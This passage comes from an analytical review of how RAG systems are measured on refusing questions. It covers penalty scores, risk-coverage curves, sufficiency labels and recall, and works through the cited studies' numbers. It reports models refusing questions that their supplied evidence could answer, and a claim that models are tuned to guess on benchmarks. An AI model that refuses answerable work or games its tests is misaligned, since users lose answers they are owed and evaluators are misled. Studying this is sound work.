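A composite score shows less about refusal as it includes more measures of other things. Song and colleagues' Trust-Score averages their refusal score from the table above, the correctness of the answers, and the quality of the citations. They trained one version of LLaMA-3-8b only on answerable questions, and it never refused a question in ASQA but still got a Trust-Score of 59.03, partly because of its citation score of 81.39. Qwen-2.5-3b, prompted with examples, had a refusal score 12 points higher but a Trust-Score of 46.93.

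A simple average over all questions can have the same effect. In the Korean test, two systems scored about 0.10 higher on the answerable questions than the one that refused often. Adding the ten unanswerable questions, where each refusal earned full credit, reversed some comparisons between systems.

Do Rosario and colleagues use a score that makes the cost of errors explicit:

*Q* = (share of replies that are correct) − *k* × (share that are wrong)

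A correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −*k*, and a refusal scores 0. If a system's answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is *p* − *k*(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is greater than *k*/(*k* + 1). With the main setting of *k* = 4, answering is worthwhile only above 80% confidence. Setting *k* = 0 gives ordinary accuracy, under which any guess with some chance of being right has a positive expected score.

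With *k* = 4, the invented model scores 0.53 − 4 × 0.23 = −0.39, worse than the 0 it would get by always refusing. It scores +0.015 with the same behavior when 90% of the questions have sufficient evidence, so this score also depends on the proportion of such questions.

The ranking also depends on the penalty. Among the three commercial products, Gemini had the highest ordinary accuracy, at 96.8%, but it ranked second with *k* = 1 and last with *k* = 9. OpenAI's product ranked first at all four penalties tested. With *k* = 4, Gemini scored 0.793 and CustomGPT.ai scored 0.767. This difference was not statistically significant, even though Gemini had answered almost every canary and CustomGPT.ai had refused most of them. There were so few canaries that, even at the full penalty, Gemini's 53 violations in 3,000 replies lowered its score by only about 0.07 compared with refusing every canary.

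## How is accuracy on answered questions traded against coverage?

An operator can make a RAG system more or less cautious without changing its model if each answer comes with a confidence score. The system gives the answer if the score is at or above a threshold, and refuses otherwise. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and it raises selective accuracy if low-confidence answers are wrong more often than high-confidence ones.

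Researchers often count errors instead of successes. Selective risk is the share of answered questions that the system answers wrongly, which is 1 minus selective accuracy. Plotting it at every threshold gives a risk-coverage curve, and the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarizes the curve in one number:

AURC = ∫₀¹ *r*(*c*) d*c*

Here *r*(*c*) is the selective risk at coverage *c*, and a smaller area is better.

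### Ten answers in order of confidence

Suppose a system has drafted answers to ten questions, and six are right. The table lists the drafts from most to least confident. Each row shows the selective accuracy if the system gives only that answer and those above it. In the last two columns, the fourth draft moves to the end because an autorater has labeled its context insufficient.

| Coverage | Ranked by confidence | Selective accuracy | Fourth answer moved to the end | Selective accuracy |
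|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Right | 100% | Right | 100% |
| 20% | Right | 100% | Right | 100% |
| 30% | Right | 100% | Right | 100% |
| 40% | Wrong | 75% | Right | 100% |
| 50% | Right | 80% | Right | 100% |
| 60% | Right | 83% | Wrong | 83% |
| 70% | Wrong | 71% | Right | 86% |
| 80% | Right | 75% | Wrong | 75% |
| 90% | Wrong | 67% | Wrong | 67% |
| 100% | Wrong | 60% | Wrong | 60% |

Moving the fourth answer raises selective accuracy at 50% coverage from 80% to 100%. At 80% coverage, accuracy stays at 75% because the system still gives six right answers and two wrong ones. If accuracy must be at least 80%, the maximum coverage is 60% with the first ranking and 70% with the second.

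Averaging the ten risks gives an AURC of 0.189 for the first ranking and 0.129 for the second. A random order would average 0.4. A perfect order would still score 0.113, because coverage above 60% must include some of the four wrong drafts. AURC therefore depends on both the model's accuracy and how well the scores rank its answers. It also gives 10% coverage, which few products would accept, as much weight as 90%.

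Moving the fourth answer to the end helps only because that answer is wrong. If the autorater had instead moved the fifth answer, which is right, accuracy at 80% coverage would have fallen from 75% to 62.5%.

High coverage can also be bad. *MuninAI* (2026), a study of an AI agent framework for research groups, reports coverage separately for questions about fabricated references and missing sources, where it should be close to zero. One model seemed to answer 28 questions about fabricated references, but 20 of these outputs were empty. A single coverage figure for the whole test would have hidden both the apparent answers and the empty outputs.

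### Setting the threshold from the cost of errors

The best threshold depends on how heavily mistakes are penalized. The penalty score used by do Rosario and colleagues gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −*k* for a wrong answer. Under this score, the system should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds *k*/(1 + *k*), which is 80% for *k* = 4. If a refusal also loses *d* points, perhaps because an employee then has to look up the answer, the threshold falls to (*k* − *d*)/(1 + *k*), which is 60% for *k* = 4 and *d* = 1.

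The threshold applies to each answer, not to the average. With *k* = 4, if the system gives the first five answers in the original ranking, four are right and the fourth is wrong. Selective accuracy is 80%, which matches the threshold, but the score is 4 − 4 = 0, no better than refusing everything. The best choice is to stop after three answers and score 3. If the fourth answer is moved to the end of the ranking, the system can give five answers and score 5.

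*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that hallucinations persist partly because developers optimize models for tests that reward guessing. It proposes changing the scoring of established benchmarks instead of adding more hallucination tests.

Refusing below a confidence threshold predates language models. C. K. Chow applied the idea to character recognition in 1957, and *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) described the best rejection rule and how error and rejection rates are related. If the probabilities are exact, rejecting the least certain cases gives the lowest error rate for any given rejection rate. One can also calculate the error rate without an answer key by adding up each accepted case's chance of being wrong.

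A language model's confidence scores are rarely exact probabilities, but this matters less for a risk-coverage curve, which depends only on the order of the scores. A model that scored every right answer 0.99 and every wrong answer 0.98 would have a perfect curve, but a threshold of 0.80 would accept all its wrong answers.

*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) shows how far confidence scores can be from probabilities. Eleven models took an 817-question multiple-choice test without retrieval. Each model listed the information it would need, rated its confidence in each item, and answered only if the average rating reached a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 had almost no effect, with coverage falling from 94.5% to 93.7% and selective accuracy rising from 88.5% to 88.8%. At 0.9, coverage fell to 87.6% and selective accuracy rose to 89.7%.

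About two thirds of the refusals at the 0.9 threshold were on questions that the same models got right when they had to answer. Overall, the method reduced wrong answers from 13.1% to 8.9% of all questions, and right answers from 86.9% to 78.7%. This trade is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least about twice as much harm as a right answer does good. An operator with a set of labeled questions can make this calculation at each threshold and choose the best one, whether or not the scores are real probabilities.

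A single *k* may also be too simple. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) assume that wrongly confirming a scientific claim is worse than wrongly rejecting one. Penalizing these errors differently gives the rule two confidence thresholds, with a higher one for "yes" than for "no". However, their evaluation counts all errors equally.

### Confidence on unfamiliar questions

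*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) applied this approach to question answering on unfamiliar material. In selective question answering, a system should refuse when its own answer would be wrong, even if the passage contains the right one, whereas in SQuAD 2.0 it should refuse when the passage doesn't contain the answer. All the questions that Kamath and colleagues used were answerable.

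In one experiment, a small reading model was trained on SQuAD and tested on an equal mix of SQuAD questions and questions from another dataset, across 20 combinations of datasets. The simplest confidence score was the probability the model gave its chosen answer. With this score, the system could answer 48.2% of the questions while keeping 80% accuracy on those it answered. The model was overconfident on the unfamiliar questions, so too many of its wrong answers had high confidence scores.

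Kamath and colleagues then trained a separate classifier, called a calibrator, to predict whether the model's answer was right. Its seven features were the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the model's five highest answer probabilities. Its training data included some questions from a third dataset, which gave it examples of the model failing on unfamiliar material. Coverage at 80% accuracy rose to 56.1%.

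At 80% accuracy, a perfect ranking of the model's answers would have allowed 74.9% coverage, which implies that the model was right on about 60% of all questions (0.749 × 0.8). At 90% accuracy, the calibrator reached only 29.4% coverage, compared with 66.6% for a perfect ranking, so most of the potential gain from better confidence scores was unrealized.

### Selective generation with a sufficiency label

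Instead of refusing whenever the context is insufficient, Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency of the context with the model's confidence. Their method, selective generation, has four steps:

1. **Estimate confidence.** For Gemma 27B, an open model, they sampled 20 responses to each question and asked the model five times whether the answer was correct. The result is a probability called P(True). This would cost too much with Gemini and GPT models, so they instead asked those models for their two most likely answers with a probability for each, and kept the higher one, called P(Correct).
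2. **Label the context.** FLAMe, the smaller rating model, reads the context in chunks of 1,600 tokens. The context counts as sufficient if any one chunk does.
3. **Combine the two signals.** A logistic regression uses them to predict whether the answer is a hallucination.
4. **Apply a threshold.** The system gives the answer if its combined score is high enough for the desired coverage, and otherwise refuses.

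In symbols, the regression estimates the chance *p* that an answer is not a hallucination as

log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *b*₀ + *b*₁*c* + *b*₂*s*

where *c* is the confidence and *s* is 1 for a sufficient context and 0 for an insufficient one. An insufficient label therefore moves an answer down the ranking by a fixed amount instead of sending it to the end. If *b*₂/*b*₁ is 0.2, for example, an answer with confidence 0.9 and an insufficient context ranks level with one that has confidence 0.7 and a sufficient context.

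Joren and colleagues compared this ranking with one based on confidence alone. On HotpotQA, this ranking raised selective accuracy by more than 10 points for Gemma 27B in the range where accuracy was highest, and by more than 5 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro near 70% coverage. The larger gain occurs where the model answers few questions. For example, at 20% coverage of 500 questions, a 10-point gain means ten more correct answers out of 100.

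There was no gain for Gemma on MuSiQue, because the regression gave the sufficiency label a coefficient of 0, which made the two rankings identical. Joren and colleagues attribute this to Gemma's low accuracy of 18.4%. When most answers are wrong, low confidence already predicts most of the errors.

That may not be the full explanation. By the Gemini autorater's labels, Gemma was right more than twice as often on MuSiQue when the context was sufficient than when it was insufficient, so an accurate label should have been somewhat informative. But the regression used labels from FLAMe, which judges each chunk separately and could easily miss evidence spread over several chunks, as is common in multi-hop questions.

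### Training the model to refuse

Selective generation needs a second model with 24 billion parameters, a large addition to a small system. Joren and colleagues therefore also tried to train Mistral 3 7B itself to refuse. They fine-tuned it on 2,000 examples from each dataset in three ways. The first version kept all the reference answers. The second replaced the answer with "I don't know" in a random 20% of examples, and the third did so in 20% chosen from those with insufficient context.

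| Training | MuSiQue: correct | Wrong | Refused | HotpotQA: correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 59.4% | 11.8% | 46.6% | 44.2% | 9.2% |
| Reference answers only | 31.4% | 68.6% | 0% | 43.4% | 56.6% | 0% |
| "I don't know" in a random 20% | 23.0% | 75.8% | 1.2% | 41.6% | 57.6% | 0.8% |
| "I don't know" in 20%, insufficient context | 23.0% | 74.8% | 2.2% | 41.2% | 56.8% | 2.0% |

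Every fine-tuned version refused less than the original model, including those trained to say "I don't know". The statement in Joren and colleagues' introduction that fine-tuning can raise the refusal rate holds only in comparison with the version trained on reference answers alone. Selective accuracy also fell in every case, from 32.7% to between 23.3% and 31.4% on MuSiQue, and from 51.3% to between 41.9% and 43.4% on HotpotQA. Only the share of all MuSiQue questions answered correctly improved, from 28.8% to 31.4%, in the version trained on reference answers alone.

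In slides about the work, Joren and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning "does not really work", but the experiment is too small to settle whether it does. Training was unstable, and results varied widely between checkpoints (saved versions of the model). The researchers kept the checkpoint with the most correct answers. Because refusals didn't count as correct answers, this choice may have favored the versions that refused least.

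Later work without retrieval suggests that the training method matters. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide, before attempting a math or science problem, whether to solve it or pass it to a stronger model. Models fine-tuned on the correct decisions alone kept an average of 34% of their original performance in math and 20% in science. Those trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct decisions, kept essentially all of it.

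They also found that a model can attempt the right number of problems but choose the wrong ones. One fine-tuned model could solve 81.8% of the math problems and attempted 82.4%, but only 79.0% of its decisions about whether to attempt a problem were correct. If it had attempted every problem, 81.8% would have been correct. The version trained by reinforcement learning made the correct decision 87.8% of the time.

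### Why compare systems at the same coverage?

Varying a confidence threshold gives a whole curve of accuracy against coverage, but a model trained to refuse usually gives one point. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem with two models in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*. The first answers 5% of questions and is right on 99% of those, while the second answers 80% and is right on 90%. As a share of all questions, the first gives only 0.05% wrong answers, compared with 8% for the second, but it also gives only 4.95% right answers, compared with 72%. These figures don't show which model is better at knowing when to refuse, because the second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

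Zhang and colleagues therefore take the coverage of the model trained to refuse, adjust the other system's threshold until it answers the same share of questions, and then compare selective risk. At a given coverage *c*, they split the risk into parts:

*r*(*c*) = *r*₀/*c* − *G*ₐ − [(1 − *c*)/*c*] *G*_d

The first term uses *r*₀, the original model's error rate when it answers every question. *G*ₐ measures how much answering improved. It is the number of wrong answers that training corrected minus the number of right answers it made wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. *G*_d measures how much refusing improved. It is the share of refused questions that the original model would have got wrong.

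In the ten-answer example at half coverage, *r*₀ is 0.4 and no answers change, so *G*ₐ is 0. Three of the five refused drafts are wrong, so the risk is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. After the fourth answer moves to the end, four of the five refused drafts are wrong, so the risk is 0.

Zhang and colleagues applied this to TruthRL, a method that trains models to refuse through reinforcement learning, using three models and three sets of factual questions without retrieval. On average, 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL refused were ones the original model would have got wrong. The share was only 59.5% for a threshold on the original model's answer probabilities, but 84.6% for a threshold on semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies between sampled answers. Since the semantic entropy threshold chose refusals about as well as TruthRL, TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers.

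Their alternative is to train a model only for accuracy and then apply a threshold. At matched coverage, its risk was 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's on average, and it won 17 of 27 comparisons. This is weak evidence that the alternative is better, since chance alone would produce at least 17 wins about one time in eight. Its practical advantage is clearer, because an operator can change the threshold at any time, whereas TruthRL's coverage barely changed even when the researchers retrained it with different rewards for refusing.

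Sometimes one system is clearly better than another even though their coverage differs. In one comparison in *MuninAI*, the model on its own answered 84.4% of questions with a selective risk of 51.8%, and the model inside the framework answered 62.8% with a selective risk of 10.4%. The framework raised right answers from about 41% to 56% of all questions and cut wrong ones from 44% to 7%, so it would score better at any penalty *k*.

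A similar calculation works for systems that select individual claims instead of whole answers. *Claim-Selective Certification for High-Risk Medical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) defines coverage as the share of important claims that the system includes, and risk as the share of included claims that the evidence does not support. On its development data, a simple threshold had 98.7% coverage and 4.2% risk, while the full method had 96.2% coverage and 1.0% risk. Even if the simple threshold dropped only unsupported claims until its coverage fell to 96.2%, its risk would be about 1.7%.

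### Risk-coverage curves for retrieved evidence

A RAG system can also apply its refusal threshold to the passages instead of the answer. CoRM-RAG (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Semantic Relevance*) scores each passage by how likely it is to lead the model to the right answer even when the user's question contains a mistaken belief, and refuses if the best passage scores too low. Liu, Yan and colleagues tested it on 3,610 questions that GPT-4o had rewritten to include a false premise, another mistaken belief or an irrelevant remark.

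CoRM-RAG's accuracy on answered questions was 52.6% when it answered all of them, 62.0% when it refused the lowest-scoring 20%, and 78.0% at half coverage. This was close to the 65.8% that a perfect ranking of the same answers would reach at 80% coverage, but further from the 100% possible at half coverage. With an ordinary reranker, which scores passages by relevance, accuracy barely changed as coverage fell, so its scores were little help in deciding when to refuse.

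The comparison somewhat favors CoRM-RAG because its training questions contained the same three kinds of distortion, although a different model wrote them. The curve also doesn't show how many refusals were due to missing evidence. For about a quarter of the questions, none of the 100 passages from the initial search contained the answer.

Refusing the least confident cases does not always lower the error rate on the cases that are answered. Abdaljalil and colleagues split each scientific claim or question into conditions and used a separate model to check each condition against the evidence. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, refusing 20% of cases reduced the error rate from about 60% to 51%. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, refusing 20% increased the error rate for all six models, for example from 51.5% to 56.0% for GPT-4o mini. The improvement they report on PubMedQA must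 therefore come from coverage below 80%.

One possible reason is that their confidence score depends on whichever essential condition has the clearest evidence, so a question can score highly even when the evidence for another essential condition is missing. Their coverage figures also need care, because they include replies of "not enough information" on SciFact and "maybe" on PubMedQA as answers.

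Misleading evidence is even harder for models to handle. Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, tested six models on 920 yes-or-no health questions, each paired with one document that supported the right answer and one that contradicted it. When the models saw only the misleading document, their average accuracy was 42.5%. Cutting coverage to 25% by refusing the least confident answers lowered selective accuracy by 2.1 points.

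Han and colleagues then trained a detector to estimate the chance *r* that an answer was wrong despite high confidence. They ranked answers by 0.5*c* − 0.5*r*, where *c* is the model's confidence. With only the misleading document, this ranking beat confidence alone by an average of 7.2 points at 75% coverage, 20.4 at 50% and 33.4 at 25%. With both documents and the misleading one first, the gains were 3.6, 10.4 and 14.4 points.

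These are target coverages, and the actual coverages did not always match them. At the 25% target with only the misleading document, models answered an average of 22.1% of questions using the new score and 38.5% using confidence alone. One model, Qwen3-4B, answered 78.3% using confidence alone, apparently because many of its scores were tied near the maximum. For the three models whose coverages differed by no more than about three points, the average gain was 32.6 points, so the mismatch does not explain the result.

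A more serious limitation is that Han and colleagues trained and tested the detector separately for each arrangement of documents. In the hardest case, every document in its training data was misleading. A deployed system would not know which arrangement it faced, so its gains would probably be smaller. A sufficiency label would not solve this either, because a misleading document can count as sufficient.

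## How do models behave when results are split by sufficiency?

Once every context is labeled sufficient or insufficient, researchers can compare how often a model is right, is wrong or refuses in each group. Joren and colleagues did this for four models from 2024: Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the smaller, open Gemma 2 27B. They used the FreshQA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue contexts that their autorater had labeled.

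Models had to answer accurately and concisely, using only the search results, and end the reply with "The answer is:". The prompt included a warning that some results might be irrelevant but no mention of refusing. A response judge compared each reply with the reference answer and classed it as correct, wrong or missing. "Missing" covered empty replies, "I don't know" and "invalid question", so some replies that denied the question's premise probably counted as refusals.

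The table gives the share of replies that the judge marked correct.

| Dataset | Context (number of questions) | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | Sufficient (350) | 89.1% | 89.1% | 73.1% | 27.5% |
| FreshQA | Insufficient (102) | 41.2% | 44.1% | 33.3% | 6.9% |
| HotpotQA | Sufficient (231) | 67.5% | 71.9% | 66.7% | 64.1% |
| HotpotQA | Insufficient (269) | 49.4% | 59.5% | 38.3% | 37.9% |
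| MuSiQue | Sufficient (223) | 83.4% | 83.4% | 74.0% | 23.3% |
| MuSiQue | Insufficient (277) | 49.5% | 61.4% | 40.4% | 10.1% |

The HotpotQA counts are inferred from the published percentages. They imply that 46% of HotpotQA contexts were sufficient, slightly more than the 44% reported elsewhere in the paper.

Every model did better with sufficient context, and the three large models improved by 12 to 48 points. In their slides, Joren and colleagues list this as expected but call it surprising that the large models were right 35–62% of the time with insufficient context (33–61% in the table). Their other main finding is that models still make many errors with sufficient context, so better search alone would not fix RAG.

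The judge was fairly lenient. When replies counted as correct only if they contained the reference answer's exact text, the large models scored 20–46% on insufficient contexts. The finding holds even under this rule, which is too strict because it rejects "Jerry Buss" when the reference answer is "Gerald Hatten Buss".

### Results with human labels

Joren and colleagues give exact figures for all three classes of reply only on the 115 human-labeled items. Of these, 63 have sufficient context and 52 insufficient, which differs by one item from the split implied by the autorater test.

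| Model | Sufficient: correct | Wrong | Refused | Insufficient: correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 14.3% | 1.6% | 9.6% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 12.7% | 4.8% | 23.1% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 3.2% | 11.1% | 9.6% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% | 17.5% | 4.8% | 7.7% | 19.2% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 27B | 71.4% | 25.4% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

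These results look rather different from the paper's headline finding. With insufficient context, all five models refused more often than they answered wrongly, and were right only 8–23% of the time. The questions may have been harder to answer from memory, since some come from datasets with many little-known people and places. The human labels are also probably more accurate than the autorater's, which would leave fewer answerable questions in the insufficient group.

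When the models answered, they were wrong much more often without sufficient evidence. Claude was wrong in 2 of its 56 answers with sufficient context and in 19 of its 24 with insufficient context. With only 52 items with insufficient context, a refusal rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the table is a poor guide to which model refuses best.

### Why do models fail with sufficient context?

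Joren and colleagues found that some of these errors came from reference answers that conflicted with the source. In other cases, the model had all the facts but failed to combine them or do the arithmetic. The researchers could not determine the cause of a substantial number of errors.

Gemma's results suggest that long contexts contributed to its poor performance. On FreshQA, it did worse with sufficient contexts than any of the large models did with insufficient ones. It did far better on HotpotQA, which Joren and colleagues attribute to the shorter contexts.

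Newer models also fail when the evidence is sufficient, often by refusing. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a test of how models use supplied passages in Japanese and English, found false-refusal rates of 25.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, 6.5% for GPT-5 and 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude's rate was 14.8% in Japanese and 37.0% in English. Claude was also the model that noticed every contradiction between passages, while many others relied on a single source. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest false-refusal rate in the human-labeled set too, so the difference between model families may be lasting.

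Reasoning before replying can make a model refuse more often even when the context is sufficient. *Less but Sufficient* (2026) tested GPT-5 on puzzles about family relationships. When the context was sufficient and unambiguous, the model refused 32.3% of the time with reasoning and 17.3% without. Reasoning also raised the refusal rate from 38.9% to 74.0% in contexts where real kinship allows more than one answer, though those refusals are easier to defend.

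### Why are models often right with insufficient context?

Joren and colleagues read the replies that were correct even though the context was labeled "insufficient" and found eight explanations. Some involve luck. A model can easily guess right on a yes-or-no question, such as whether the United States will have a total eclipse this year, or on one with few options, such as "Which band has more members, Chvrches or Goodbye Mr. Mackenzie?" If a question is ambiguous, such as one about the spouse of a *King of the Mountain* cast member, the model may happen to choose the intended reading.

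The model may also have learned the answer in training, either all of it or only the part that the passages lack. One question asks which role an actress from *Claudine's Return* played in the television series *Married... with Children*. The context lists the film's actresses but not their roles in the series, so the model has to supply the role from its training.

The remaining explanations cast doubt on the label. A model may infer a link that the passages leave unstated, as in the Mickey Mouse question, or reason through many steps, as in the women's cycling question. The last explanation is that the autorater or the response judge made a mistake.

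Only guessing and recall break a context-only policy, so it matters how often each explanation applies, but Joren and colleagues do not give counts. They believe that knowledge from training explains most of the correct answers. However, when they removed the questions each model could answer without passages, the models still gave many correct answers.

On MuSiQue, labeling errors could explain much of the result. If 75 of the 500 questions really lacked evidence, the middle of the range estimated earlier, then the autorater mislabeled 202 of the 277 contexts it called insufficient. If GPT-4o answered these 202 correctly as often as it did the other sufficient ones (83.4%), they would account for 168 of its 170 correct answers in the "insufficient" group. The true share is surely lower, because the mislabeled questions probably needed longer reasoning. Gemini had only 137 correct answers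 in this group, so its accuracy on the mislabeled questions must have been below 83.4%. Still, GPT-4o's 61.4% accuracy in this group is a poor estimate of how often it can answer without evidence.

Studies that vary what a model can remember test the memory explanation more directly. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), models labeled attributes of people, such as occupation, from short texts. When the text named a public figure but did not reveal the attribute, GPT-5.6 Luna gave a specific label 359 times, relying on what it remembered about that person, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always replied that they could not determine the attribute. *MemoReason* (2026) compared the same tasks with real and invented facts. Models answered without evidence more often when the facts were real, but the difference was not statistically significant. The effect of memory therefore seems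 to depend heavily on the model and the task.

### Does adding context make models refuse less?

Joren and colleagues report that refusals fell when models received retrieved passages, from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o, and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. They suggest that any context may make a model more confident. Rashtchian and Juan present the finding under the heading "Adding context leads to more hallucinations".

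These figures are hard to compare, partly because the passage reporting them does not name a dataset. A chart elsewhere in the paper shows that Gemini's 100% is for FreshQA, where refusing without documents is reasonable because many answers change over time. Claude's 52% is probably its refusal rate for insufficient contexts only. It cannot be the rate over all questions in any of the three datasets, because Claude answered 51–64% of each correctly.

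If so, the figures compare all questions without context to only those with insufficient context. Claude's overall fall in refusals would be even larger. Its 84.1% fits FreshQA, where it can have refused at most 36% of all questions when given passages. But most FreshQA contexts were sufficient, and a model should refuse less when it receives the answer.

The prompt might also have contributed. Joren and colleagues publish a no-context prompt for only two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 3 7B, and it includes an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain. If the large models had a similar instruction without passages but not with them, that difference alone could have reduced refusals when passages were added.

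The two small models had that instruction in both conditions, so this problem does not affect their results. The arrows show the change from no passages to retrieved passages.

| Model | Dataset | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MuSiQue | 2.8% → 19.6% | 20.8% → 26.8% | 76.4% → 53.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA | 18.8% → 36.8% | 24.2% → 22.8% | 57.0% → 40.4% |
| Mistral 3 7B | MuSiQue | 6.6% → 28.8% | 63.6% → 59.4% | 29.8% → 11.8% |
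| Mistral 3 7B | HotpotQA | 32.0% → 46.6% | 60.4% → 44.2% | 7.6% → 9.2% |

Refusals fell in three of the four cases, but wrong answers rose only for Llama on MuSiQue. For these models, context mostly increased the number of correct answers. The figures do not show whether the models refused less when the passages were insufficient.

### Where does the rise from 10.2% to 66.1% come from?

Chen, Hua and Xiao write that wrong answers rose from 10.2% without context to 66.1% with insufficient context. They cite Joren and colleagues but don't name a model or dataset. The figures come from an article by Rashtchian and Juan, who report them for Gemma.

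The article does not name the dataset either, but only MuSiQue fits the 66.1% rate of wrong answers. On HotpotQA, Gemma answered 37.9% of the insufficient questions correctly, so it could have been wrong on at most 62.1%. On FreshQA, no whole number of wrong answers out of 102 gives 66.1%. On MuSiQue, 66.1% corresponds to 183 wrong answers out of 277, which leaves 28 correct answers and 66 refusals.

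The figures should not be generalized to all language models. The other three models answered 40–61% of the same questions correctly, so each was wrong on at most 60%. Gemma also did badly on MuSiQue when the context was sufficient, and many of the 277 contexts probably did contain the evidence. The 10.2% appears to cover all 500 questions, so the two percentages seem to describe different sets of questions.

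### What can't the split show?

The sufficient and insufficient groups contain different questions, so a gap in accuracy between them can arise even if the passages have no effect. For example, a hypothetical model ignores its passages and correctly answers 80% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones. A search finds sufficient context for 80 of 100 easy questions and 20 of 100 hard ones. The model would correctly answer 70 of the 100 questions with sufficient context (64 easy and 6 hard) and 40 of the 100 without it (16 easy and 24 hard). This 30-point gap is as large as many that Joren and colleagues measured.

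If models answering without passages were much less accurate on one group than the other, that would show that the group was harder to begin with. Joren and colleagues give no-context results only for each dataset as a whole.

The labels may also favor some models. Gemini 1.5 Pro labeled the contexts and was one of the models tested, and a Gemini model graded the replies. If Gemini marks a context as sufficient only when it can follow the reasoning, the sufficient group will contain questions that suit Gemini.

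Matched pairs control for question difficulty because both halves ask the same question. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) took 1,000 multi-hop questions and replaced one key fact in each context with an irrelevant one. The four models tested still answered 33–57% of the questions when the fact was missing, and refused 6.5–26% when it was present. Removing the fact raised each model's refusal rate by 25 to 41 percentage points. On 762 single-hop questions, where a language model rewrote the contexts and two postgraduate students checked them, the rise was 40 to 61 points. Models therefore respond to missing evidence itself, but they often answer anyway, especially when the answer takes several steps.

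Models often answer from insufficient evidence even when told to refuse. Chen, Hua and Xiao told 12 open models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer, and gave them 300 sufficient and 300 insufficient cases from their six datasets. The models still answered 40.0–99.3% of the insufficient cases, and refused up to 29.7% of the sufficient ones. Larger models were better at telling the two kinds of case apart, though they were not always more cautious. In the Qwen3 family, the gap between refusal rates on insufficient and sufficient cases rose from 17 percentage points for the smallest model to 40 for the largest.

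Results also depend on how obvious it is that information is missing. *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026) gave models five irrelevant documents per question. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemma 4 31B detected that the answer was missing in more than 99% of cases, and GPT-5 nano in 94%. A model that passes this test may still fail when the passages lack only one needed fact.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) includes a condition with the evidence withheld, but it does not treat every verdict in that condition as a clear error, because matching does not show which correct answers came from memory.

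## How are refusal and retrieval recall analysed together?

Splitting results by sufficiency shows how a model responds to the contexts it gets, but not how often the search supplies good ones. Researchers usually judge the search by its retrieval recall, which they can calculate from the passages that annotators marked as relevant to each question.

### Recall at *k* and finding every marked passage

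Recall at *k* is the share of a question's marked passages that appear among the first *k* results, averaged over all questions. If a question has two marked passages and the first five results include one of them, its recall at 5 is 50%. A stricter measure counts a search as successful only if the first *k* results include every marked passage.

Search methods can rank differently on these measures. *The RAT* (von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods on 10,000 HotpotQA questions, each with two marked paragraphs. The recall figures below are calculated from the paper's published counts.

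| Search method | Both found | One found | Neither found | Recall at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword-based | 21.8% | 52.3% | 25.9% | 48.0% |
| Meaning-based | 15.1% | 47.2% | 37.7% | 38.7% |
| Hybrid of the two | 20.7% | 56.5% | 22.8% | 48.9% |

The hybrid has the highest recall, but the keyword method finds both paragraphs slightly more often, and this stricter measure is the relevant one for questions that really need both. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) therefore treats the share of questions with all their facts retrieved as a ceiling on how often a system can be both correct and faithful to its evidence.

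Recall at *k* is also a fair comparison only when systems return results of similar length. Khoeurn and colleagues compared their Korean policy system with LightRAG, which returns much longer passages. LightRAG's recall at 5 was 14.7%, compared with 48.1% for their system. When they counted everything each system returned, LightRAG's recall was higher, at 59.4% compared with 56.0%, but it had returned over five times as much text. They therefore prefer to measure recall within a fixed amount of text. In the first 3,000 characters, LightRAG found 29.1% of the marked evidence and their system found 51.7%.

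Even when recall is high, the evidence may not reach the model, because many systems shorten or drop passages to fit a length limit. Bala (2026), in *Recall Is Not Enough*, gave models 160 tokens of context per HotpotQA question. Even when the search had found every marked passage, the answer's text was missing from the final context 27% of the time. The models' answers exactly matched the reference 50% of the time when the context included that text and 11% when it didn't. Some of the contexts counted as missing the answer contained it in other words, and few systems have such a tight limit. But recall is more informative when researchers calculate it from the text the model sees.

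### Why do recall and sufficiency disagree?

Von Däniken and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini judge whether each HotpotQA context was sufficient. Their published rates imply the following split for the hybrid search.

| | Judged sufficient | Judged insufficient |
|---|---|---|
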